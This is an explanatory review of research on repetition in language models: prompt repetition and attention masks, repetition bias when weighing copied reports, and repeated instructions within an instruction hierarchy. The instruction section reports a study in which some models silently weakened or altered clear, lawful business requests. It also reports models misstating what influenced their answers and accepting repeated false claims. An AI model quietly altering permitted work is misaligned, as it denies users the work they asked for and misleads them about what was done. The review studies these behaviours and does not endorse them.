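| plum (2nd) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
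| which (2nd) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| sour (2nd) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a prompt begins with "lime" and later asks which fruit is sour. In the first copy, "lime" can attend only to itself, so the model processes it without the question. In the second copy, "lime" can attend to the whole first copy, including "sour", so the model can represent it as a possible answer. The last token gains the least from repetition because it could already attend to the entire prompt in the first copy.

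Giving the prompt twice can improve how the model reads it. This is different from emphasis, which gives one part of the prompt more influence than the rest. Repeating a single sentence can add emphasis, but repeating everything leaves each part's share of attention roughly unchanged, so emphasis is unlikely to explain any improvement.

### Seven models without reasoning

Leviathan and colleagues tested prompt repetition in February and March 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They gave each model ten tests and asked it to answer without reasoning first. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses.

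The researchers designed two of the tasks to show the benefit. In NameIndex, the model reads a list of 50 names and gives the 25th. The question comes after the list, so with one copy of the prompt, the model processes every name before it reaches the question. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. In MiddleMatch, the model finds the item between two given ones in a list of 40 with many repeats. These two tasks account for 14 of the 70 comparisons. At least 33 of the other 56 showed significant gains.

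The multiple-choice results fit the causal-mask explanation well, because repetition helped more when the options came before the question than after it. Padding the prompt with periods to the length of two copies did not improve accuracy, so a longer input alone was not enough. A third copy made little difference on most tasks but often helped substantially on NameIndex and MiddleMatch.

### Repeating only the question

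An earlier experiment found no statistically significant effect from repeating the question. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, gave five models 500 questions from each of three reading datasets and stated each question one, three or five times. The largest gain was 6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset.

Shaier and colleagues repeated only the question, while prompt repetition repeats the whole prompt. In their main setting, the passage came before the question, so the question's tokens could already attend to the passage. The passage's tokens could not attend to the question, and adding more copies of the question after the passage did not change that. Repeating the whole prompt would have added a second copy of the passage, whose tokens could attend to the first copy of the question.

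This difference does not explain all of the results. In another setting, the models received no passage, so repeating the question meant repeating nearly the whole prompt. Accuracy changed by at most one point for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, although both had benefited from repetition in Leviathan and colleagues' tests. These questions mainly test what a model remembers from training, so reading a short question better may not help much.

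The result from a third setting is harder to reconcile with the causal-mask explanation. The question appeared both before and after the passage, so the passage's tokens could attend to the first copy. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was on average 0.7 points lower than with the question only at the end. On one dataset the models already scored 90% to 99%, which left little room for improvement. Sampling error could also easily have hidden a small gain, since with 500 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2 points.

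### Changing what the options can attend to

Better evidence comes from experiments that change the attention itself. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options. Leaving out the passage gave almost the same result as putting it last. The models could still recite the options, so they had not forgotten them.

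Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%, closing more than half of the gap. It also moved the options closer to the answer, which might have helped by itself. The researchers therefore left the text unchanged and replaced the options' internal representations with those from the passage-first prompt. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points, so representing the options in light of the passage accounts for much of the benefit.

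Another experiment used the passage-first prompt but blocked attention from the options to the passage. Accuracy fell by 26.8 points to 42.5%, well below the 54.5% for the passage-last prompt. If the block had only removed the options' access to the passage, the two accuracies should have been similar. The block probably also disrupted the models in other ways, so the 26.8-point drop overstates the importance of this access.

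Results from other architectures support the explanation. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter language model with attention in both directions, showed almost no gap between the two orders. FalconMamba-7B, which processes text from left to right without attention, showed a gap of 18.5 points. The problem therefore seems to come from one-way processing in general, of which the causal mask is one form.

Repetition may do more than give a model access to later text, since removing the mask also gives that access but worked less well in one comparison. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, tested both methods on tasks that require a label for every word, such as marking the names of people and places. They fine-tuned seven models with each method. Repetition had the best average score for all seven, beating the better of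 two ways to remove the mask by 0.1 to 3.1 points on a 100-point scale.

For each model, the researchers report results for the number of copies that worked best, between three and nine, which gives repetition an advantage in the comparison. Removing the mask also changes how a trained model works, and fine-tuning may not fully repair the damage. But Kukić and colleagues suggest that repetition also does better because extra copies give the model more capacity to process each word.

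### More room to compute

Every additional token passes through all the layers and can attend to the prompt before it, so a model could use these positions for intermediate calculations even if the tokens mean nothing. Earlier models apparently could not do this. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from meaningless filler on common question-answering and math tests, and the periods in Leviathan and colleagues' experiment did not help either.

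Some newer models answer math problems more accurately when the prompt repeats the problem or adds filler text. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models that had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. On a set of mostly easy competition problems, five copies of the problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.2%. A single copy followed by the numbers 1 to 300 raised it to 51.0%, and 300 words of placeholder Latin had about the same effect. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on generated arithmetic problems.

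| Model | One copy | Ten copies | One copy, then counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

For Opus 4.5, the extra computation that added text allows could account for nearly all of the gain. GPT-5.2 benefited from copies of the problem but not significantly from filler, and filler made Gemini 3 Pro much worse, so the content of the added text matters for these two models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing from ten copies, although both benefited from prompt repetition in Leviathan and colleagues' tests. Repeating the prompt can help a model find a name in a list even if it doesn't help the model do arithmetic.

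In a larger run on the arithmetic problems, most of Opus 4.5's gain came from the second copy. Its score rose from 46.2% with one copy to 55.1% with two and 60.4% with ten, and forty copies added nothing more. Claude Haiku 3, a much weaker model, rose from 6.1% with one copy to 7.2% with two, then fell to 5.5% with forty.

### Questions about images

Vision-language models turn an image into tokens and process them together with the text. The usual prompt puts the image before the question. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found that four of five open models did worse on the NaturalBench test when the question came first. This conflicts with the causal-mask explanation, according to which putting the question first should help because the image tokens can then attend to it. NaturalBench counts a group of related questions as correct only if the model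 gets all of them right, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with the image first.

Putting the question before the image changed how the model represented the image, but it also left hundreds of image tokens between the question and the answer. When the researchers blocked the answer position's direct attention to the question, accuracy on a set of yes/no questions fell by 5.6 points if the question came last but did not fall if it came first. In the question-first prompt, the answer position was hardly using the question. A second copy can therefore help by letting the image's tokens attend to the question and by putting the question next to the answer.

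Giving the image and question twice raised the score on NaturalBench to 37.4%. Part of this gain could come from letting image tokens attend to more of the image. In Qwen3-VL, each image token can attend only to earlier image tokens, but tokens in a second copy can attend to the whole first image. Gemma-3-27B doesn't have this limit, because its image tokens attend to each other in both directions. The order of image and question made no significant difference to its NaturalBench score, but giving both twice raised that score from 22.6% to 25.5%. Its score on Winoground, a test of matching captions to images, rose from 20.8% to 31.8%.

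The Gemma result rules out one-way attention within the image as the only cause. It doesn't contradict the broader explanation, because even Gemma's image tokens can't attend to a question that comes later. Gemma was also the largest model in the test, so its size may explain why the order mattered so little.

In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of letting an image attend to the question by comparing the order "image, question, image, question" with "image, image, question, question". Both prompts contain the same tokens, but the second image can attend to the question only in the first order. That order scored higher in all three models, by 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2 points. These gains are small, but they can't come from a longer prompt or from repeating the image alone.

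The extra computation that added tokens allow seems to help with images too. Zhang and colleagues replaced the second copy of an image with a blank white image. On reasoning tests, MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, did better with the blank image than with the second copy. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained almost nothing from the blank image, so this benefit also depends on the model.

Repeating the image and question also helped more recent commercial models. Across 12 tests, the average score rose by 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The average also rose for all nine open models in the main experiment, although the increase was within the margin of error for three of them, including Gemma-3-27B.

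### Why reasoning removes most of the benefit

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, prompt repetition significantly helped in 5 of 28 comparisons and hurt in 1. The other 22 showed no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, where repeating text questions added 3.1 points when the model had to answer directly but only 0.7 when it could reason first.

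A likely reason is that a reasoning model makes its own second copy of parts of the prompt. Its reasoning comes after the prompt, so the parts it restates there can attend to the whole original. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured this copying in seven reasoning models on math problems with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Between 20.0% and 43.7% of the three-word sequences in their reasoning also occurred in the prompt. This overlap shows that the models restate a lot of the prompt, but not that restating it improves their answers.

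Ok and Lee also found that putting the passage last lowered accuracy less when models used reasoning. In Gemini 3 Flash, the gap between the two orders shrank from 11.8 points to 2.0. In the 21 smaller models the gap halved, but accuracy fell in both orders under a different scoring method, so that result is harder to interpret.

Repetition helped with image questions even when the model could reason. Giving the image and question twice raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average score by 1.3 points when it answered directly and by 1.4 when it could reason. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, gained 2.2 to 2.9 points at three levels of reasoning effort. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can restate a question in its reasoning but can't write the image tokens again.

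### Repeating only part of the prompt

Much of a full second copy may be unnecessary. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to pick out the tokens that are hardest for a model to predict from the preceding text. Their method appends about 15% of the prompt's tokens after the original. On seven tests, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9% with one copy of the prompt, 68.5% with two and 68.3% with one copy plus the selected tokens. Repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less.

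The result suggests that a few words account for most of the benefit, but some of the gain may come from emphasizing those words rather than from having the model read them again. The method introduces the selected tokens with the phrase "Pay attention to these key tokens", and repeating only some words gives them a larger share of attention.

Full repetition also reduced accuracy on some tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 62.5% to 60.3% and Gemma 4 E4B's from 74.0% to 72.9%. So although Leviathan and colleagues found no significant losses in their experiment, that doesn't mean repetition is harmless for every model.

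### What a second copy costs

A second copy doubles the space the prompt takes up in the KV cache. For a prompt with $L$ tokens, it raises the number of pairs of positions that attention processes from $L(L+1)/2$ to $L(2L+1)$. In the four-token example, the number rises from 10 to 36, and as prompts get longer, the increase approaches a factor of four.

Repeating the whole prompt only doubles the computation in the feed-forward blocks, so total computation grows less than attention computation does. In Widjaja and colleagues' tests, where prompts averaged 236 tokens, full repetition roughly doubled the total prompt-processing computation. Their partial repetition method used 79% as much computation as full repetition and about 60% as much cache. The choice of what to repeat matters more with images. For Qwen3-VL-8B, repeating the image and question multiplied the cache by 1.98 and the attention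 computation by 3.94, while repeating only the question increased them by 1% and 2%.

Users may not notice a slower response when a short prompt is repeated, because the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. Leviathan and colleagues measured no increase in response time except for Claude models on very long requests. But each new token of the answer attends to twice as many prompt tokens, and a prompt that fills more than half of the context window can't fit twice.

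Leviathan and colleagues suggested keeping only the second copy in the cache, which would remove the extra work while the model writes its answer. When Widjaja and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, the average score fell to 64.4%, below the 66.9% for a single copy, and accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 84.2% to 76.6%, possibly because discarding the first copy also discards the first token, which many attention heads use as a sink.

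## When a repeated claim is taken as better supported

Repeating a claim does not normally add evidence that it is true, although repeating a prompt can help a model read it. Repetition bias means favoring a claim because it appears more often, when the extra copies add no independent evidence. Recognizing this bias requires first working out how much the copies should count.

### Agreement and independence

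Bayes' rule describes how a report $E$ should change the odds of a claim $H$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a newspaper is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. The report raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a second, equally reliable newspaper investigates separately and reports the same thing, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second newspaper simply reprints the first one's article, it will contain the claim whether or not it is true. The reprint therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and they stay at 4 to 1.

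Many reports fall between these extremes, as when two reporters interview the same witness and each misunderstands part of the story. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such reports should count. Each report in their model is correct 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports whose errors are independent raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 86%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the three count as 1.7 independent reports and raise the probability to 74%. If the correlation is 1, they count as one report and raise it to 65%.

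One objection is that repetition can itself be informative. An editor may check a story before reprinting it. If editors reprint 60% of true stories and 30% of false ones, a reprint doubles the odds that a story is true, so odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1. Frequent repetition may also show that people consider a claim important or agree on it. But a claim can be important without being true, and agreement is evidence only to the extent that people had separate grounds for it. The objection therefore justifies some increase in confidence when a model knows that someone checked the claim before repeating it, but not when one account posts the same thing twice.

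Copies are common in the material models read. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy in another outlet. Most of the genuine copies they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. Medicine has a similar problem, because one clinical trial can lead to several publications. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link these publications and treat the study as the unit of evidence.

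### Two accounts, or one account twice

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models respond to the number of sources or to the number of copies. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. The people and organizations were fictional, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The models then chose between answers A and B. The researchers measured source preference as

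$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C),$$

where $C$ is the prompt with unattributed tables and $C'$ is the same prompt with a source named for each. They averaged this over 7,440 pairs of tables, shown in both orders. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

The researchers then set a government source against social media and gave the social media side extra support in one of three ways. The table shows how many percentage points the average source preference moved.

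| Support for the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 33.90 |
| One table attributed to both accounts | 6.17 |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.04 |

When the social media claim appeared in two tables, every model switched to preferring it, even if both tables came from the same account. When one table was attributed to two accounts, the models still preferred the government's claim, so they were responding mainly to the repeated text. A second account should matter more than repetition by the same account, because it might be a second witness. The comparison is imperfect, since a model might treat a table attributed to two accounts as one joint statement. Contextual entrainment may also contribute to the effect of the second table.

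Sources still had some influence. Most models preferred a repeated table with no source to a sourced table that appeared once, but repetition had a stronger effect when neither table named a source.

### Reprints in several newspapers

In Metales and colleagues' main experiment, models read reports from invented news outlets, then judged whether a claim about an invented person was true or false. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true.

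| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

Llama and phi4 accepted claims much more often after three copies. Gemini Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, which left little room for an increase. The rise in Gemini Pro was not statistically significant. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had no other information.

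Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. When three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, phi4 accepted 93% of the claims, so a longer prompt doesn't explain its drop. Llama's acceptance fell to 40% in that test, so length may matter for Llama.

The number of outlets mattered too. When all three copies came from the same outlet, phi4 accepted 62% of the claims and Llama accepted none. Llama's result is surprising because Llama 3.2 3B was one of the models that preferred a claim repeated by a single account in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the model in that experiment had to choose between two conflicting claims, so a small advantage could decide the answer, while here it could reject the only claim it saw.

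Gemini Pro accepted differently worded reports more often than identical ones. This is partly reasonable, because reporters who work separately rarely write the same paragraph. But anyone can reword an article, so different wording doesn't prove that reports are independent.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared the effects of paraphrases and distinct documents on four models. The models answered controversial yes-or-no questions and then read up to ten documents that opposed their answers. Paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, and distinct documents changed 63% to 68%. However, when an answer did change, it took fewer distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). These averages leave out answers that never changed, so the average for paraphrases may be higher partly because they also changed more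 resistant answers. The results show that rewording can be very persuasive, but not that each paraphrase is more persuasive than a new document.

### When the prompt explains where reports come from

Models are better at telling repeated evidence from new evidence when the prompt traces each report to its origin. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested this with invented scenarios in which messengers pass on observations. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a message changed the share of answers favoring one side by 2.0 percentage points, and having a second messenger relay the same observation changed it by 5.7. Having the second messenger relay a separate observation changed it by 58.7 points, compared with 75.0 in GPT-5.4 and 42.3 in GPT-6 Sol.

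The same models don't always use this information. In another part of the benchmark, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of their evidence, the sources' independence changed GPT-6 Sol's answers by only 0.7 points. A model can also identify a relevant fact without using it. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better track record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records had no effect on which one its answers agreed with.

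Shao and colleagues' prompts gave the reliability of the reports and the correlation between the reports' errors, so each model's answer could be compared with the exact probability. Without any special instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of that probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Other models overcounted. When three reports together were worth only one, Claude Haiku 5.5 treated them as worth about 2.9, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5. Starting from even odds, a weight of 5.5 gives a probability of about 97%, when the correct answer is 65%. GPT-6 Luna instead often repeated the starting probability.

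Strong models can therefore avoid double counting when they have all the numbers, but ordinary documents rarely provide them. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact probability in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Many of the mismatches are not necessarily mistakes, since the exact probability depends on numbers the models no longer had.

### Warnings and instructions

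The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to treat repetition as added support. Schuster and colleagues instructed the model to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preference for government sources.

A warning that copies share a source can also make a model reject true claims. When Metales and colleagues told Gemini Pro that three copies came from one source, it rejected every claim, true or false. After a single report without a warning, it had accepted 64% of the false claims. If it had counted the copies as one report, it should have accepted about as many as before. The model seems to have treated the warning as a reason for distrust. Llama and phi4 hardly responded to the warning.

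Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed this instruction perfectly, but it made their answers worse when the reports were partly or fully independent. With fully independent reports, it increased their average squared error by 0.044. Haiku, which tended to overcount, had its error rise by 0.030 when the reports were fully independent and fall by 0.030 when they were fully dependent. The instruction is most useful when a model tends to overcount and the documents are close copies.

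### Training and removing copies

Schuster and colleagues reduced repetition bias further by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B. They used a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, $f_t$, and trained a student, $f_s$, to give the teacher's original answers even when one of the tables appeared twice. The training minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(C'_U)\,\|\,f_s(C'_U)\big) + 0.8\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(C'_U)\,\|\,f_s(C'_R)\big),$$

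where $C'_U$ is a prompt without repetition, $C'_R$ is the same prompt with a repeated table, and $D_{KL}$ measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities. The first term preserves the model's preferences between sources, and the second penalizes changes caused by repetition.

The training examples involved newspapers and private individuals, but the method also worked for governments and social media users. When a government table competed with a repeated unattributed one, the method and a prompt to consider the sources together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government in that comparison. When the competing table came from social media, the effect fell by 78.3%.

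The method teaches a model to ignore repeated tables, not to recognize independent evidence. After training, the model's responses to two accounts with a table each were closer to its responses to two accounts sharing one table. This is an improvement if the second account copied the first, but a model trained this way might also ignore the repetition when two witnesses independently report the same fact.

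Another approach is to remove copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues grouped reports that seemed to come from the same article and showed the model only one from each group. They tested this on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims. When the extra reports were direct copies, the share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9%. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 points. Llama had a similar drop in accepted false claims, but the share of true claims it accepted fell by 10 points.

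Telling repetition apart from independent support depends on finding the copies. A detector that compared wording missed all 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. One that compared names, dates and figures caught 81% to 91% of these rewrites, but only 17% of the cases in which journalists had written separate articles from the same source. Neither detector can identify sources that secretly agree on a false story without copying each other.

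### The illusory truth effect

Psychologists have known since 1977 that people rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, which they call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Language models show a similar effect in some experiments, though the cause may be different.

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated with the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003. Participants rated statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, and then rated a second set that included some of the same statements. For a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, earlier exposure raised truth ratings by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. The increase was smaller for statements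 that already seemed true. Exposure did not raise ratings of interest, sentiment or importance.

The effect disappeared when participants rated a statement's truth both times. For GPT-3, this may be because the second prompt listed the ratings from the first round, so the model could repeat its earlier answer.

Newer models do not all behave like GPT-3. Bouleimen and colleagues used the same 100 statements in their social media simulation. Psychologists call it the mere exposure effect when familiarity raises ratings on every scale. The table shows the average difference between repeated and new statements on a seven-point scale. All differences are statistically significant except those for truth and importance in GPT-5-nano.

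| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The researchers attribute Gemma's pattern to an illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose the most. They attribute Qwen's to mere exposure because its importance ratings rose even more. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, while its ratings on the other scales fell. GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements as less interesting.

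The difference between Gemma and Qwen is less clear than these labels suggest. Gemma also rated repeated statements as more important and more cheerful, so a general effect of familiarity could explain part of its higher truth ratings. Qwen's truth ratings rose more than its ratings of interest or sentiment. A one-point difference also may not mean the same thing on a truth scale as on an importance scale.

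The choice of model, type of rating and repetition together explained only 6.4% of the variation in scores. Differences between statements explained 24.3%, and those between the surrounding feeds 25.3%. An average effect of one point is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will rate a particular claim in a particular feed. The experiment compared five exposures with none, so it can't show whether five have more effect than one.

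### Probabilities, ratings and beliefs

A forced choice, a rating and a free answer can give different results for the same claim because they measure different things. In a forced choice, as with task accuracy, even a large change in probability may leave the chosen answer the same. A rating depends on how the model uses the scale, and in a free answer the model can point out that the sources disagree.

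A forced choice also hides uncertainty. When Schuster and colleagues let models answer that the question could not be settled, most rarely did, but Qwen2.5-32B gave this option an average probability of 59.4% when the tables had no sources. The models kept their preferences between types of source. When Metales and colleagues also added an "Unsure" option, Gemini Pro accepted 11% of the false claims after one report and 59% after three copies, while phi4 accepted 33% and 96%. Forcing a choice therefore does not fully explain the effect of repetition in these models.

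A model's description of what influences it may be wrong too. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document affected its answer most, then checked by removing the documents one at a time. The model was right for only 26% of the questions. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models sometimes reject a suggested answer when asked to check it but use it when asked to solve the problem. In logic problems, they adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected.

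These gaps are a reason to be careful with the word "belief". Naphade uses it for the probability that a model assigns to "Yes", which is clear enough as a technical definition. But in ordinary use, someone who believes a claim will usually rate it as true, rely on it when answering related questions, and defend it when asked in different ways. A shift in one of these doesn't show that the others have shifted. Schuster and colleagues reject the idea that models have beliefs they can introspect on, and attribute the preferences they measured to patterns in the training data. Researchers can test for something closer to belief by repeating a claim and checking whether ratings, free answers and answers to related questions all change together, though this wouldn't settle whether models have minds.

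"Belief" also suggests something that lasts, but GPT-3 had no memory that could carry the effect from one prompt to another. Griffin and colleagues therefore rejected a design that put the first reading and the later rating in separate prompts.

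## Repeated instructions and which instruction wins

People often repeat an instruction to show that it matters. Repeating an instruction in a prompt might only make a language model less likely to overlook it. It might also have a much bigger effect, making the model follow that instruction over others that conflict with it.

Salience, compliance and authority are easy to confuse. Salience is how noticeable an instruction is, which depends on its position, its wording and the number of copies. Compliance is how often the model follows it. Authority is its rank when it conflicts with another instruction. This rank depends on who gave the instruction, so repeating it doesn't raise its authority.

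An instruction's authority doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, even when no other instruction conflicts with it. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the request without saying so in 42.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The average for the other 13 models was 5.8%.

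### Where authority comes from

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) traces the instruction hierarchy to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues, who wanted models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, express this ranking as a formula. Each instruction $I_i$ has a level $A(I_i)$, which is 0 for system messages, 1 for user messages, and 2 for tool output, documents and chat history. Its weight is

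$$w_i = B^{K - A(I_i)},$$

where $K$ is the depth of the hierarchy and $B$ is a large number. A program then selects the set of compatible instructions with the greatest total weight.

If $B$ is 100, one system instruction weighs as much as 100 user instructions, so it beats 50 copies of a conflicting user request. For a system instruction to win against any number of copies, $B$ must be larger than the number of instructions in the context. Within a level, repetition adds weight, so two copies of "answer in French" outweigh one "answer in English" unless the program merges duplicates first. Yang and colleagues set aside conflicts within a level because they consider them rare in practice.

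OpenAI publishes its own version of the hierarchy in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a chain of command, covering instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision includes an updated chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

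*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the version from early 2025, says that when two instructions have the same rank, explicit instructions beat implicit ones and later instructions beat earlier ones. Under these rules, a user who writes "answer in French" five times and then "answer in English" once should get an answer in English. Another request for French would change the language back, but only because it came last.

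None of these criteria depends on how many times an instruction appears. The 2026 revision may still give repetition an indirect role, because it adds guidance on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. A user who has asked for short answers in three conversations probably wants a short answer in the fourth. Repetition would then be evidence of the user's preference, but it wouldn't give that preference priority over a developer's instruction.

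### A second copy without a conflict

The best evidence on duplicating instructions comes from Lavrenko's experiment with medical questions and eight steps with headings. On average, adding a second copy of the instructions raised full compliance from 90.22% to 93.17%, which cut failures by 30%. The results differed greatly depending on where the copies were placed.

| Position of the instruction | Copies | Passed all eight checks | Correct answers |
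|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 60.90 |
| System message | 1 | 88.81 | 60.38 |
| Before the question | 1 | 92.57 | 59.62 |
| After the question | 1 | 89.29 | 60.62 |
| System message and before | 2 | 91.52 | 60.33 |
| System message and after | 2 | 94.52 | 60.62 |
| Before and after | 2 | 93.48 | 59.67 |
| All three | 3 | 93.24 | 60.14 |

Moving a single copy of the instruction from the system message to just before the question raised compliance by 3.8 points, more than the average gain from adding a second copy. When the instruction was already just before the question, adding a copy to the system message lowered compliance by about a point. The largest gain, 5.7 points, came when the instruction was already in the system message and a second copy was added after the question. A single copy after the question did little better than a single copy in the system message, so being last can't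 explain this gain by itself.

The first copy of the instruction accounts for most of the compliance, since without it a model has no reason to use the eight headings. With three copies, compliance was about the same as the average with two. No placement had a significant effect on the share of correct answers.

The extra copies also made models more likely to break the instruction's rule against choosing an answer before the third step. Lavrenko found that premature answers rose from 1.52% of responses with one copy to 2.30% with two and 3.12% with three. With two copies, models also restated slightly more of the question's vocabulary before answering, but they wrote 7.5% more text, and among responses of similar length the difference was within the margin of error.

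A human reader might not notice the improvement in compliance. Lavrenko audited 30 pairs of responses in which automatic checks had found a gain, without knowing which prompt had produced which response. Lavrenko had set a standard of 28 confirmed gains in advance, but confirmed only 10 and saw no difference in the other 20 pairs.

Small differences can still matter if another program processes the response. Lavrenko tested a system that detects certain statements in a model's answer and edits the answer as the model writes it. For one kind of sudden hearing loss, a second copy of the instruction raised the share of answers that mentioned steroids, the appropriate treatment, from 84.2% to 97.1%. For another kind of hearing loss, it lowered the share that kept to the right diagnosis from 78.6% to 73.8%.

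### Reminders

A reminder refers back to an instruction without repeating its content. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) studied whether reminders help o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B follow formatting rules, such as writing only in capitals, while they work on something else. The models followed 86% to 89% of the rules when the prompt contained only a short writing task with a rule, and 67% to 72% when it also contained five math problems.

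Mittal then put the rule under a heading in capitals that called it important, and ended the prompt with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." When the prompt contained five math problems, compliance with the rule rose to between 93% and 100%. The heading could explain some of this increase. The revised prompt also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. With one math problem, their responses averaged 317 tokens instead of 624.

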